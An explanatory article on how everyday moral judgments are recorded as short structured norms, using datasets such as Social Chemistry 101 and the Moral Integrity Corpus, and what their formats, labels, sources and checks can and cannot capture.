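# Everyday moral judgments as short structured norms: formats, coverage and limits

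## What a structured norm is

A structured norm is a short statement that evaluates a type of action and has marked parts or labels that a program can use. A typical one is "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 292,000 such sentences about everyday conduct. Annotators (paid workers who write, label or check a dataset's entries) wrote the sentences and then labelled, among other things, how bad each action is and whether it is legal. Other researchers record norms as ratings on a scale, as frames with slots to fill, or as logical formulas.

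A sentence like this usually generalizes a judgment about a particular event. Suppose a neighbour makes a smoothie at five on a Tuesday morning, and the person in bed next door hears it through the wall and thinks, "That was rude." The judgment is about one neighbour on one morning, and it draws on things the person happens to know, such as how thin the wall is and whether anyone has complained before. The norm leaves out these details and applies to anyone who runs a blender at that hour.

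A structured norm gives researchers a statement that they can put to other people and apply to cases nobody has reacted to yet, but it leaves out the reason for the judgment. "5am" stands in for "while people nearby are asleep", so the sentence as written also applies to a farmer who lives alone, miles from anyone. Whether a norm can have exceptions and still be true is a separate, hard question. Somebody also has to choose which type of action the norm should be about, because the event doesn't settle it. Making a smoothie at 5am supports both "It is rude to wake your neighbours" and "It is wrong to be inconsiderate", and these differ a good deal in what else they apply to.

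In social science, a norm is a rule about what members of a group may, must or must not do. It holds in the group whether or not anyone has written it down. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes both the ban on theft and the rules about how loudly to talk. A structured norm is at best a record of such a rule. A dataset can contain a sentence that no group holds anyone to, so it matters what kind of fact the sentence is supposed to record.

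### Doing, approving, enforcing, being right

At least four kinds of fact could lie behind an entry about blenders.

| What the entry records | The blender version | How one would find out |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | People in this building rarely run blenders at 5am | Count |
| What people approve of | Most people here think it rude | Ask them |
| What a group enforces | Anyone who does it here can expect a complaint | Watch what happens to those who do it |
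| What is in fact right | It is wrong to run a blender at 5am | Moral argument |

Social psychologists call what most people do the descriptive norm, and what most people approve or disapprove of the injunctive norm. The two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated them in an experiment in a hospital parking garage. Each of 139 visitors returned to their car to find a handbill under the wiper and no bin in sight. Every two hours, the researchers switched between keeping the floor clean and littering it with wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups. On the clean floor 11% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 41% on the littered floor. The gap was wider when an accomplice drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of the driver: 6% then littered in the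 clean garage and 54% in the dirty one. When the accomplice only walked past, the figures were 14% and 32%.

The researchers did not ask these drivers what they thought of littering, but relied on earlier work for the premise that Americans widely disapprove of it. If that premise is correct, the drivers' behavior changed with what other people seemed to have done, while disapproval of littering stayed the same. The two kinds of norm can also change separately over months. *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions* (2025) cites data from the Swiss COVID-19 vaccination campaign, in which the tone of the media mainly influenced what people thought others approved of, while beliefs about what others did stayed close to actual vaccinations.

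A format can keep the two apart by giving each its own slot. Olson and Forbus, in *Learning Norms via NL Teachings*, do this with a frame that has places for a behaviour, a context, an evaluation and a prevalence. Their frame for cheating has "Impermissible" as its evaluation and "Sometimes" as its prevalence, and there is nothing odd in that. In the same format the blender norm might look like this:

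```
behavior:     running a blender
context:      5am
evaluation:   Impermissible
prevalence:   Rarely
```

"Rarely" is a guess, since the English sentence doesn't indicate how often people do it. "Impermissible" is a riskier guess, because "rude" is a weaker word.

Enforcement is separate from judgment, since a person can think the blender rude and never say so. Many theorists nonetheless hold that a regularity is a norm only if it is enforced. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) borrows the example of animals in a dry landscape that all drink at one water source. The landscape explains why they all do this, and no animal is punished for drinking elsewhere. The paper counts a pattern as a norm only if members of the group sustain it by how they react to those who follow it and those who break it. A norm can also exist without the matching behavior. *Social Norms*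 (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts a report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. An observer would have seen little or no sharing, even though the duty to share shaped how they hunted.

Social Chemistry 101 has separate labels for moral judgment and "cultural pressure". Annotators marked some actions as good or bad but free of pressure, and others as morally neutral but under strong pressure. They estimated this pressure without observing anyone enforce a norm, so the label records their opinions about enforcement.

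*Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) separates what a population thinks should be done from what should be done, using a hateful Twitter post as the test. The post is good evidence of attitudes in the society it came from, but it gives no reason to share them. The same is true of a pleasant entry about blenders, although the difference is easier to overlook there because most readers agree with the entry.

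### Two meanings of "descriptive"

The word "descriptive" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Descriptive ethics studies what people judge right or wrong without endorsing those judgments, whereas normative or prescriptive ethics tries to establish what is right or wrong. A descriptive norm is what people in a group usually do, whereas an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. A researcher who reports that most people disapprove of running a blender at 5am is therefore doing descriptive ethics but reporting an injunctive norm.

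Forbes and colleagues use "descriptive norm" in two senses. They first define their sentences as descriptive cultural norms, meaning that the sentences record people's judgments rather than prescribe behaviour. Later they match their legality label to "prescriptive norms", what one ought to do, and their cultural pressure label to "descriptive norms", what one is socially influenced to do. The second match is wrong in the terms of Cialdini and colleagues, because injunctive norms work through pressure from other people, while descriptive norms concern how common a behaviour is. None of the collection's twelve labels records how often people do something, so anyone who reads the pressure label as a measure of common behaviour will draw false conclusions.

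### Obligatory, optional, forbidden and merely rude

An action's deontic status is its standing as obligatory, optional or forbidden. Logicians usually take obligation as basic and define the other notions from it. *Deontic Logic* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the traditional scheme. Writing O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*" and ¬ for "not":

- *p* is forbidden when O¬*p*: its absence is obligatory.
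- *p* is permissible when ¬O¬*p*: its absence is not obligatory.
- *p* is optional when ¬O*p* and ¬O¬*p*: neither it nor its absence is obligatory.

In this scheme, everything permissible is either obligatory or optional. An obligation does not imply that people fulfill it, so one cannot infer *p* from O*p*.

Suppose a friend lends you a car and wants it back by noon. Returning it by noon is obligatory, keeping it longer is forbidden, and buying the friend dinner as thanks is optional. These are the three deontic statuses. Buying dinner is also good, but evaluations such as "good", "bad" and "rude" rank or characterise an action without settling its deontic status. For example, a guest can be rude to leave before dessert and still be entirely free to go.

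"Rude" also differs from "bad". Philosophers call words like "rude" thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate, while thin words like "good" only evaluate. *Thick Ethical Concepts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits the term to Bernard Williams. Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, used "rude" as the central example and held that conduct is rude when it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. If that is right, the blender norm contains a short explanation of what is wrong with using the blender. Replacing "rude" with either "bad" or "forbidden" removes that explanation, and "forbidden", the replacement the four-slot frame encourages, also makes the verdict harsher.

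### Moral rules and conventions

From the 1970s, the psychologist Elliott Turiel and colleagues argued that people treat moral wrongs, such as hitting another child, as different in kind from breaches of convention, such as wearing pajamas to school. As *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) summarises the theory, a moral rule does not depend on anyone's authority and applies in other places and times, and breaking it is usually serious and usually has a victim. A convention helps people coordinate, may be purely local, and no longer applies if someone with the right authority suspends it. In the standard test, researchers ask people how bad an act was, why it was wrong, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it or if it happened in another country. In the early studies, the answers fell neatly into these two patterns,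 even among children of three and a half.

The features in each bundle don't always occur together, as judgments about spanking show. Kelly and colleagues objected that nearly all the harms in those studies came from the schoolyard, so they tested a wider range online with 1,635 adults, each of whom saw one pair of scenarios. In one pair, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting his classmates. Only 5% of participants said the spanking was OK when the law and the principal forbade it, compared with 44% when both allowed it. The boy's pain is the same in both versions, so on Turiel's account permission should have made no difference.

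*Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction* defends the older view on the grounds that the victims in the adult scenarios are themselves wrongdoers being punished, and people may reasonably think that punishment requires authority, whereas hurting the innocent is wrong with or without it. This is a plausible explanation for spanking. It is less convincing for hair-pulling, a schoolyard harm for which approval also rose with permission, from 4% to 14%, although most people did not change their verdict. The boundary is also unclear when no one is being punished. Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, found that 62 four-year-olds rated taking more chalk than another child about as bad as a breach of convention and clearly less bad than hitting, though psychologists have usually treated fairness as a moral matter.

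The blender example is also hard to classify as either moral or conventional. A house rule that allowed kitchen noise at all hours would partly excuse the neighbour, and the norm would no longer apply in a town where everyone gets up at four. The lost sleep is still a real harm. An annotator who must label the sentence "moral" or "conventional" will therefore leave out something true.

### What people want structured norms for

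Some researchers collect norms to learn about the people who hold them. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) worked with ratings from 555 Americans, who had judged how appropriate 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, are in each of 15 situations, such as a job interview or church, on a scale from 0 to 9. They then used the same ratings to test language models. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, came closer to the average rating than any of the 555 participants did, and three later models from that year beat at least 96% of them. Some of the remaining errors were strange. For example, GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at about 3, while people rated it at 7.7.

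The comparison was not quite even, because the models were told to predict the average rating while the participants gave their own. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is already a person's estimate of a shared standard. That may often be true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on social norms reports interviews in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple and, on average, guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A person's own view can differ widely from their estimate of the common view, and an entry that begins "It is rude to" doesn't show which of the two its writer meant.

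Other researchers train models on norms. Forbes and colleagues did this to generate new norms for situations outside their collection. Some have the more ambitious hope of using norms to guide artificial agents, and Anagnou and Salge cite a proposal to align AI systems with the norms that suit their roles instead of with people's preferences. Olson worries that an agent which learns only from people's verdicts will be right only if it is lucky in its teachers. He proposes giving the agent a few moral first principles that no amount of training data can override, and having it check what it learns against them. To find out whether an agent still depends on luck, he suggests adapting the moral/conventional test by training the agent on ordinary verdicts, then retraining it on the same verdicts reversed, to see whether it gives up its conventions but keeps its morals. This test requires knowing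 which norms are moral and which are conventional, and the adults who changed their minds about spanking do not settle that.

Whether a collection is fit for any of these purposes depends on things that the blender sentence does not show. One is whether its format can record that a neighbour was asleep, or only the blender and the hour. Others are who wrote the entries, which events prompted them, and who checked them. It also matters whose daily lives the entries cover and which kinds of conduct they leave out. Finally, if the person using the blender was making a liquid meal for a sick child, the short norm may give the wrong verdict, or it may never have been meant as a final verdict.

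## The one-sentence format: a judgment and an action

Social Chemistry 101 uses rules of thumb, single sentences that each join a judgment to an action. In "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", "it is rude" is the judgment and the rest is the action. Forbes and colleagues collected 292,000 rules of thumb by showing annotators 104,000 situations, mostly the titles of forum posts and advice columns, and asking for one to five rules about each. Annotators had to write as if explaining acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. The rules average ten words, and about 260,000 of them are distinct.

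### The writing rules

Every rule of thumb must contain a judgment and an action. For a situation in which a narrator tells their husband not to buy his dream boat, "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" meets this requirement, but "Boats are expensive" does not. Because the two parts are easy to separate, researchers can ask other people to judge the same action. However, the format has no place for a reason, though some annotators supplied one anyway. One entry condemns pretending to smoke "because it's unhealthy to smoke", but the reason then becomes part of the action, where a program can't distinguish it from a description of what the person did.

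A rule of thumb must also make sense to someone who has not seen the situation. Another narrator was angry with a sister who skipped their father's funeral because of his criminal history. "It makes them feel bad" fails because a reader can't tell who "they" are. An acceptable answer is that relatives may cut off contact with a person who commits serious crimes. Without this requirement, the sentences would be useless for judging other events, but the annotator has to decide which facts belong in the rule and leave out the rest. Here the rule includes the crimes but omits the funeral, which was what the narrator was angry about.

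The rule still has to come from the situation. "It's rude to point at people you don't know" is a good norm, but it is not an acceptable response to a narrator who wants to uninvite a friend from a wedding. The link matters because an annotator, usually someone other than the writer, later labelled which person in the situation should follow the norm. This requirement also limits the collection to norms that its situations bring to mind. Nobody is likely to write the blender norm, for example, without a prompt about noise, neighbours or early mornings.

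Annotators also had to write norms that were broader than a single event without being vague. Forbes and colleagues reject "Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude" as too specific and "It's rude to be cheap" as too vague, but they accept "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores". The accepted sentence covers many cases and still applies to the one last Tuesday. It also reverses the verdict, because both rejected sentences condemn the person who didn't tip. A more exact description of an action brings in facts that matter to the judgment, so the level of generality can decide the outcome. Forbes and colleagues concede that this requirement can be the hardest to assess, and their examples are inconsistent. Elsewhere they give the rule that it is rude to be selfish as a model of suitable generality, and it is hard to see why that should pass if "It's rude to be cheap"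 fails.

When annotators wrote several rules about one situation, each had to contain a different idea. Someone who had written "It's irresponsible to avoid the chores you are assigned" could not add that it is responsible to do them. Forbes and colleagues assumed that such inversions are usually trivial and not worth collecting. They are right about chores, but some inversions are false. For example, it is good to buy dinner for a friend who lent you a car, but it is not bad to skip it. Since annotators left inversions out, a rule of thumb doesn't indicate whether its opposite holds. A program that fills in the opposites will treat some optional kindnesses as duties.

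### One punch, four rules

Forbes and colleagues give one rule of thumb for the situation "Punching someone": "It is unacceptable to injure a person." They give four for "Punching a friend who stole from me."

| Rule of thumb | Whose conduct it concerns | Its bearing on the event |
|---|---|---|
| It is unacceptable to injure a person | The narrator's | Condemns the punch |
| People should not steal from others | The friend's | Condemns the theft |
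| It is bad to betray a friend | The friend's | Treats the theft as a betrayal |
| It is OK to want to take revenge | The narrator's | Permits the wish behind the punch |

To write the rule about betrayal, the annotator has to connect the theft and the friendship mentioned in the situation. The other rules stay closer to the words of the prompt.

The four rules draw a reader's sympathy in different directions, but they do not contradict each other. A person can accept that it is OK to want revenge but unacceptable to hit someone to get it. The rules would contradict each other if they included one such as "It is OK to hit someone who steals from you". Another of the paper's examples comes closer to a contradiction. A narrator asks a boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex. One rule condemns telling other people whom to spend time with, while another permits asking a partner to stop doing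 something that makes you uncomfortable. Both rules apply to the narrator's request, and whether they contradict each other depends on how far asking differs from telling.

The rule against injury has the same wording in both punching situations, and the provocation appears only in the three separate rules that the theft added. Most people who hear the story will want to know whether the theft excuses the punch, at least in part. The four rules don't include an answer, and they have no weights or ranking from which a program could work one out.

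### The labels

Once a rule was written, a worker completed what Forbes and colleagues call a breakdown. The worker copied out the judgment and the action separately, rewording where necessary, and then labelled them. The paper counts twelve labels but describes only eleven with a fixed set of answers. The twelfth may be the flag for confusing, vague or low-quality rules, which workers applied to 2% of rules.

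The table below applies the eleven labels to the blender norm, assuming the situation is "making a smoothie before work while my neighbour sleeps". The answers are plausible ones chosen for illustration.

| Label | What the worker decides | Blender norm |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who should heed the rule | The narrator |
| Actor | Whom the action most concerns | The narrator |
| Taking action | Whether the actor does it in the situation | Probable |
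| Category | Morality, social norm, advice, or "it is what it is" | Social norm |
| Moral foundation | Which of five moral concerns apply | Care/harm |
| Agreement with the rule | What share of people would accept the sentence | 75–90% |
| Agreement with the judgment | What share would judge the action this way | 75–90% |
| Judgment | Very bad, bad, expected/OK, good or very good | Bad |
| Legality | Legal, tolerated or illegal where the worker lives | Legal |
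| Cultural pressure | From strong pressure against to strong pressure for | Pressure against |
| Agency | Something people do, or something that happens to them | Agency |

The labels for target, actor and taking action connect the norm to the people in the situation. Three workers first marked every phrase in the situation that refers to a person, and the narrator was always on the list. The label for taking action has five possible answers, from "explicit" to "explicitly not". Using the blender is labelled "probable" because the situation mentions a smoothie but no appliance. In a situation about not tipping a bartender, tipping is labelled "explicitly not". Without this label, a program could not tell whether someone in the situation follows the norm or breaks it. The sleeping neighbour would also be on the list of people, but no label identifies the person whom an action harms, so the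 fact that makes using the blender rude appears only in the text of the situation.

Two labels record estimated agreement, one with the sentence as written and the other with the action's position on the five-step scale from very bad to very good. The two can differ because of the sentence's wording. Someone who thinks running a blender at 5am is selfish but not exactly rude would reject "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" and still agree that the action is bad. Workers chose the scale position that matched the writer's judgment, regardless of their own view, and could use the agreement labels to mark an opinion as unpopular. This lets the collection include controversial views without presenting them as common.

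The moral foundations come from a theory in social psychology that moral judgment rests on a few basic concerns. Forbes and colleagues use care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each paired with its opposite, and leave out liberty, a later addition to the theory. Workers could choose several foundations or none. Because "care/harm" is a single label, it applies both to a rule about comforting someone and to a rule about hurting them, so readers have to tell from the judgment whether the action is considered good or bad.

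Legality concerns the law, while cultural pressure concerns what other people encourage or discourage. Using a cellphone while driving, for example, is "generally 'illegal'" but often goes unpunished. Cultural pressure can come from family, friends or society at large, and workers answered according to their own feelings or those of people they know.

The category and agency labels help to identify sentences that are not really norms for conduct. "It is nice to be tall" belongs under "it is what it is", and taking prescribed medicine belongs under advice. Feeling upset when someone calls you a name is an experience, while staying mad about it for two days counts as agency. The distinction is subtle, and workers used their discretion. Forbes and colleagues kept all the categories in their experiments, so the figure of 292,000 includes a lot of advice and general observation. Anyone who wants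 only moral rules has to filter by category, a label that allows several answers at once.

### A score that isn't a measurement

To plot the collection, Forbes and colleagues turned two of the labels into numbers and multiplied them. Judgment runs from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good), and agreement from 0 (almost no one) to 4 (nearly everyone):

```
score = judgment × agreement
```

With the labels above, the blender norm scores −1 × 3 = −3. In the published data, a worker labelled the action in "It is wrong to hurt your significant other" as very bad, with nearly universal agreement, which gives −2 × 4 = −8, the lowest possible score. The order looks right, but it doesn't follow that hurting a partner is a bit less than three times as bad as running the blender.

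The labels are ordinal, meaning they rank answers but don't measure how far apart they are. In a footnote, Forbes and colleagues call plotting such values as numbers an abuse of notation, and multiplying two of them worse. They offer the graphs only as illustrations.

A small change to the coding can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose half the population thinks one action is very bad (−2 × 2 = −4), and most people think another is bad (−1 × 3 = −3). The first action scores lower. If "very bad" is coded as −1.4 instead of −2, the scores become −2.8 and −3, and the second action scores lower. Both codings keep the answers in the same order, and the labels give no reason to prefer either number.

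A score of zero is also ambiguous. Wearing clothes is "expected/OK" and everyone agrees, so it scores 0 × 4 = 0. The paper's example of a sentence that almost nobody accepts, "Murdering people is great", scores 2 × 0 = 0. Multiplication therefore gives a rejected judgment the same score as a neutral one, even though near-universal rejection of that sentence is strong evidence that people think murder is wrong.

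### "Rude", "wrong", "expected" and "OK"

The first words of a rule of thumb convey the strength of a judgment, among other things, and people recognise these differences. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people consistently ordered expressions of prohibition by strength, with "frowned upon" weaker than "unacceptable" and "unacceptable" weaker than "forbidden". The judgment label in Social Chemistry 101 is coarser. Its description of "bad" includes "frowned upon", "rude" and "unkind", so mild disapproval and plain condemnation can receive the same value.

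The judgment words also differ in kind, which a finer scale would not fix. "Rude" is a thick word, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, and replacing it with "wrong" loses the description. "It is OK to run a blender at 5am" permits the act without recommending it. "It is understandable" excuses the person without necessarily condoning the act.

"Expected" can express either a demand or a prediction. Forbes and colleagues accept "You're generally expected to have a clean home", which is a demand. They also give "expected" as the judgment in the rule "The holidays are expected to be especially difficult for those that are grieving", which is a prediction. "Normal" has a similar double use. The paper's example of a good answer about college tests, "It's normal to be stressed out by exams", neither requires nor forbids anything.

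The judgment scale gives "expected" and "OK" the same middle value, 0, which merges what people must do with what they may do. In the published data, "You should always pay your bills" and "It's okay not to care for Christmas" both have this value. The bills entry came from a situation about not wanting to pay a bill, and a worker marked the action as explicitly not happening. A program that uses only the judgment and action labels can't distinguish breaking a norm from declining an option. The cultural pressure label helps in this case, since it shows strong pressure to pay bills and none about Christmas, but the strength of the pressure doesn't always match whether a duty exists.

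Workers also don't always label the same word in the same way. When a rule called it rude to refuse a meal that someone made for you, one worker labelled the act as bad. For "Ghosting people is rude", which is about cutting off contact without explanation, another worker labelled the judgment "expected/OK" but recorded strong cultural pressure against the act. Both rules still contain the word "rude", so a researcher who cares about the difference between rude, wrong and forbidden should keep the original wording beside the label.

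### What obligation words do to language models

The wording also affects language models. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took sentences with no obligation in them and inserted "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". For example, "I put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake after her run" became a sentence about what the parent ought to do. They then asked language models from 2024 whether each sentence was deontic, that is, whether it expressed an obligation, and told the models to consider its context and meaning.

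GPT-4o classed 2% of about 440 everyday sentences as deontic, but 98% when the sentences contained an obligation word. Among the six models with exact figures, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest rise, from 0% to 54%. On average, the models classed sentences with "must" as deontic 86% of the time, compared with 83% for "ought to", 79% for "should" and 64% for "have to". Negated forms such as "must not" had a similar effect.

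People also respond to words like "must". Park and colleagues asked 100 university-educated participants to rate ten sentences each on a scale from 1 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation). Adding "must" to the everyday sentences raised the average rating from 1.90 to 3.33. The same change raised GPT-4o's average from 0.10 to 4.90. The two sets of averages are not strictly comparable, because 0.10 is below the participants' minimum rating of 1, but the added word changed the model's answers far more.

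Whether this is a mistake depends on what the question means. "I must play with the boy's cars" grammatically expresses an obligation, even if no one has a duty to play with toy cars, and a model that answers "yes, deontic" may be classifying the grammar. Two other results support this reading, at least for some models. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Exaone 8B answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without an obligation word. The other models still answered yes more often when the sentence had one. The researchers also wrote 110 scenarios in which something prevents a person from meeting an obligation, such as a family emergency on the morning of a promised shift at a food bank. Adding "must" to these had only a small effect, in no consistent direction, on whether the models answered that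 the person still had to comply.

When the prompt included two examples of real obligations, two of false ones and a request to reason first, the average share of everyday sentences that models classed as deontic fell from 88% to 28%. Their answers on sentences with real obligations hardly changed. The high initial share therefore seems to come at least partly from how models interpret the question.

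This matters for rules of thumb because many of them open with "you should" whether they state a duty or a tip. Forbes and colleagues print a rule that people should seek advice if they don't know how to act. This is sensible, but ignoring it wrongs nobody. A model that relies only on the word "should" would group it with "People should not steal from others". The category label is meant to distinguish the two, but it helps only if users of the collection give it to the model along with the sentence.

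Language models also use obligation words differently from people in writing. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) counted seven expressions, including "must", "should", "have to" and "need to", in texts of the same kind by people and by AI models.

| Type of text | AI, per 10,000 words | People, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Short narratives based on news articles | 9.9 | 13.5 |
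| Answers to questions | 21.8 | 29.2 |
| Fiction | 7.6 | 25.7 |
| School essays | 25.3 | 52.9 |

The fiction and the essays allow the fairest comparison, because GPT-4o and the people wrote to the same 150 prompts in each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote stories to the same fiction prompts and used these expressions 9.7 times per 10,000 words, close to GPT-4o's figure. Hart and colleagues also looked at personal advice and at replies to posts on r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Social Chemistry 101 takes some of its situations from this forum. In the advice and replies, people used the seven expressions about 50 times per 10,000 words, while eleven AI models used them between 13 and 33.5 times.

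The gap varies by word. Across the narratives and the question answers, people wrote "have to" 5.3 times per 10,000 words and the AI models 1.7 times. People also used "should" more often, at 6.1 against 4.6. The AI models used "must" more often, at 3.4 against 2.5, and "need to" slightly more often, although GPT-4o barely used "need to" in the school essays. Hart and colleagues think that models have learned the style of formal and instructional prose, where "patrons must" is more usual than "you have to". That explanation fits most of the pattern, but they acknowledge that training models to give measured advice could also produce it, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

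Word counts are an imperfect measure of obligations. They include uses of "must" that express inferences, as in "it must be raining". Hart and colleagues list "must be a witch", from a story about a mother and her strange daughter, as an expression of obligation, though it reads more naturally as a guess about what someone is. Many of the stories, by people and by GPT-4o, contain none of the seven expressions, and the human author used them more often in only 55% of pairs. The averages depend on a minority of texts that use them heavily. The list also omits "rude", "wrong" and "OK", so the gap may not extend to the evaluative openings of rules of thumb. Still, the counts are a reason to check whether a model writing norms has replaced "have to" and "should" with more formal wording.

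### Rules of thumb about what a chatbot says

A rule of thumb can also judge a reply in a conversation. For *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a question from the internet forum AskReddit and an answer from one of three early chatbots. Each annotator wrote one rule about the answer. The collection has 99,000 distinct rules for 38,000 question-answer pairs.

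In one example, somebody asks whether the chatbot ever smokes marijuana illegally, and the chatbot answers that it does so to relax, because marijuana helps with anxiety. The answer breaks two of the rules paired with it, "It is bad to use harmful substances" and "Breaking the law is wrong". It fits two others, "It's okay to try recreational drugs" and "You should be able to use any kind of medical treatment that works". As with the punch, the rules come from different moral concerns and no label ranks them. But here they all apply to one reply, and each rule has a label for whether the reply agrees with it, disagrees with it or does neither.

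This label for alignment serves the same purpose as target, actor and taking action in Social Chemistry 101. It suits conversation better, because whether a reply is offensive can depend on the question it answers. It is harmless for a chatbot to say it has discovered how much it loves its sister, unless it was asked about its latest romantic interest. Some questions, such as which member of your family you would choose to kill, have no good direct answer.

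Ziems and colleagues drop legality, cultural pressure, category and agency. They add liberty to the moral foundations, so annotators can mark the marijuana rules about personal choice as concerning liberty, not just as exceptions to harm or authority. Annotators also estimate what percentage of people worldwide would agree with the rule, rate how severe it is to break it from 1 ("fine") to 5 ("worst"), and write a revised answer that follows the rule or stays neutral.

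Suppose a chatbot, asked about its mornings, replies that it blends a smoothie at five every day and the people next door can live with it. An entry might look like this:

```
rule of thumb:       It is rude to run a blender at 5am.
reply alignment:     disagree
global consensus:    75–90%
violation severity:  2 (unwise)
moral foundation:    care
revised answer:      I get up at five, but the blender waits until eight.
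```

Social Chemistry 101 has workers rate the action, while the Moral Integrity Corpus uses a new severity label to have them rate the breaking of the rule. For a prohibition, the two ratings are much the same. For a duty, the change is useful because "You should pay your bills" no longer falls in a neutral middle, and an annotator can mark not paying as serious. The label works less well for permissions. Someone who never tries recreational drugs hasn't broken the rule that it is okay to try them, so it is unclear what a severity score for that rule would measure. The steps of the scale also mix standards, since "unwise" describes imprudence, "bad" does not, and "rude" fits neither standard very well.

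The consensus label also rests on limited evidence, because the annotators all lived in the United States and were guessing at world opinion. When new annotators labelled the rules without seeing the conversations, agreement on the four sets of labels was fair to moderate, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.72.

The revised answer is the largest departure from the original format. A rule of thumb in Social Chemistry 101 judges an action but does not say what the person should have done instead. The Moral Integrity Corpus supplies one acceptable alternative, which a developer can use to train a chatbot to give better answers as well as to block bad ones. But that alternative only needs to satisfy one rule. An annotator who chose "Breaking the law is wrong" and another who chose the rule about medical treatment could both follow the instructions and write opposite replies to the marijuana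 question.

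## How norm collections are written, checked and enlarged

Anyone collecting norms must first choose the situations that will prompt them. Forbes and colleagues took the 104,000 situations for Social Chemistry 101 from four sources.

| Source | Situations | Example | Conduct it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum | 30,000 | "not wanting to do household chores" | Disputes in which the writer may be at fault |
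| r/confessions, a Reddit forum | 32,000 | "I'm scared of being a dad" | Secrets, betrayals and private feelings |
| Dear Abby, an advice column | 12,000 | "Family of Six Tries Not to Be a Burden on Weekend Hosts" | Relatives, guests and manners |
| ROCStories, a corpus of short stories | 30,000 | "Her husband surprised her on her birthday with plane tickets!" | Ordinary, mostly uncontroversial events |

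About 70% of the situations come from the forums and the advice column, where people mostly write because something has gone wrong, such as a neighbour running a blender at 5am. Uneventful situations are therefore rare. The stories balance this a little, but Forbes and colleagues picked story sentences that seemed to mention two people, so conduct that involves nobody else is rarer than it would be in a random sample.

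They used only the titles from the forums and the column. The title "Not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend", for example, doesn't specify whether she has a cold or cancer, and the annotator has to write a norm without knowing. They removed administrative posts and holiday greetings, and tried to filter out the most hateful confessions by keyword. They also ignored r/AmItheAsshole readers' votes on who was in the wrong. Annotators could mark a situation as unclear, sexual or disturbing and skip it, and the published data includes these marks, so others can filter further.

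Norms can also come from watching behaviour instead of asking writers. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) reviews such methods, some of which treat any behaviour that occurs often enough as a possible norm. Such a count measures what people do, which may differ from what they approve of. Observation can also miss prohibitions that everyone obeys. If nobody in a building runs a blender at 5am, an observer can't tell whether a norm forbids it or nobody wants to. A program that learns by trial and error could find out, but only by running the blender and disturbing the neighbours.

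Newer collections often draw on older ones. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) labels 3,323 norms as either universal or specific to a culture, and 156 of its 975 universal norms come from Social Chemistry 101. Forbes and colleagues had limited Social Chemistry 101 to English-speaking cultures in North America. Labeling its norms universal therefore makes a much wider claim, and the only support for that claim is the new annotators' agreement.

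### Checking work that has no answer key

Quality control for rules of thumb concentrates on form, because a reviewer can reject "Boats are expensive" for containing no judgment but can't mark the blender norm wrong for being too harsh. Forbes and colleagues gave applicants a paid test, with a quiz on each writing rule and a manual review of sample norms. Those who passed entered a staging pool, where reviewers read everything they wrote. They then joined the main group, whose work the researchers spot-checked in every batch.

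The process left 137 workers, who produced 292,000 rules and 365,000 sets of labels. Each worker produced about 4,800 items on average, so one worker's habits can affect thousands of them. If every rule has at least one set of labels, at least three quarters have exactly one, so a label such as "75–90% of people agree" is usually a single worker's guess.

The researchers had 50 workers label each of 400 rules to see how much such guesses vary. Women and people in more urban areas tended to estimate higher agreement for the same rule. The differences were too small to detect from a single label, but averaging over 50 workers can reveal them.

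When several people label the same item, researchers usually report a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa doesn't show that a label is correct, since people with the same upbringing can agree on a norm that others reject. The value also depends on which items remain when kappa is calculated.

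For ScopeBench, for example, three annotators saw each norm with a proposed label and agreed or disagreed with it. Liang and colleagues kept the norms for which at least two annotators accepted the label, which cut 4,345 candidates to 3,323. The annotators were unanimous on 97.4% of those. Later, two other people labelled 100 of the remaining norms, seeing only the text, and reached a kappa of 0.78. If both used the two labels about equally often, they agreed on roughly 89 of the 100 norms. A likely explanation for the difference is that people accept a proposed label more readily than they arrive at it themselves. The original annotators of culture-specific norms also knew the culture in question. The filter can't explain the difference, because both figures describe norms that had passed it.

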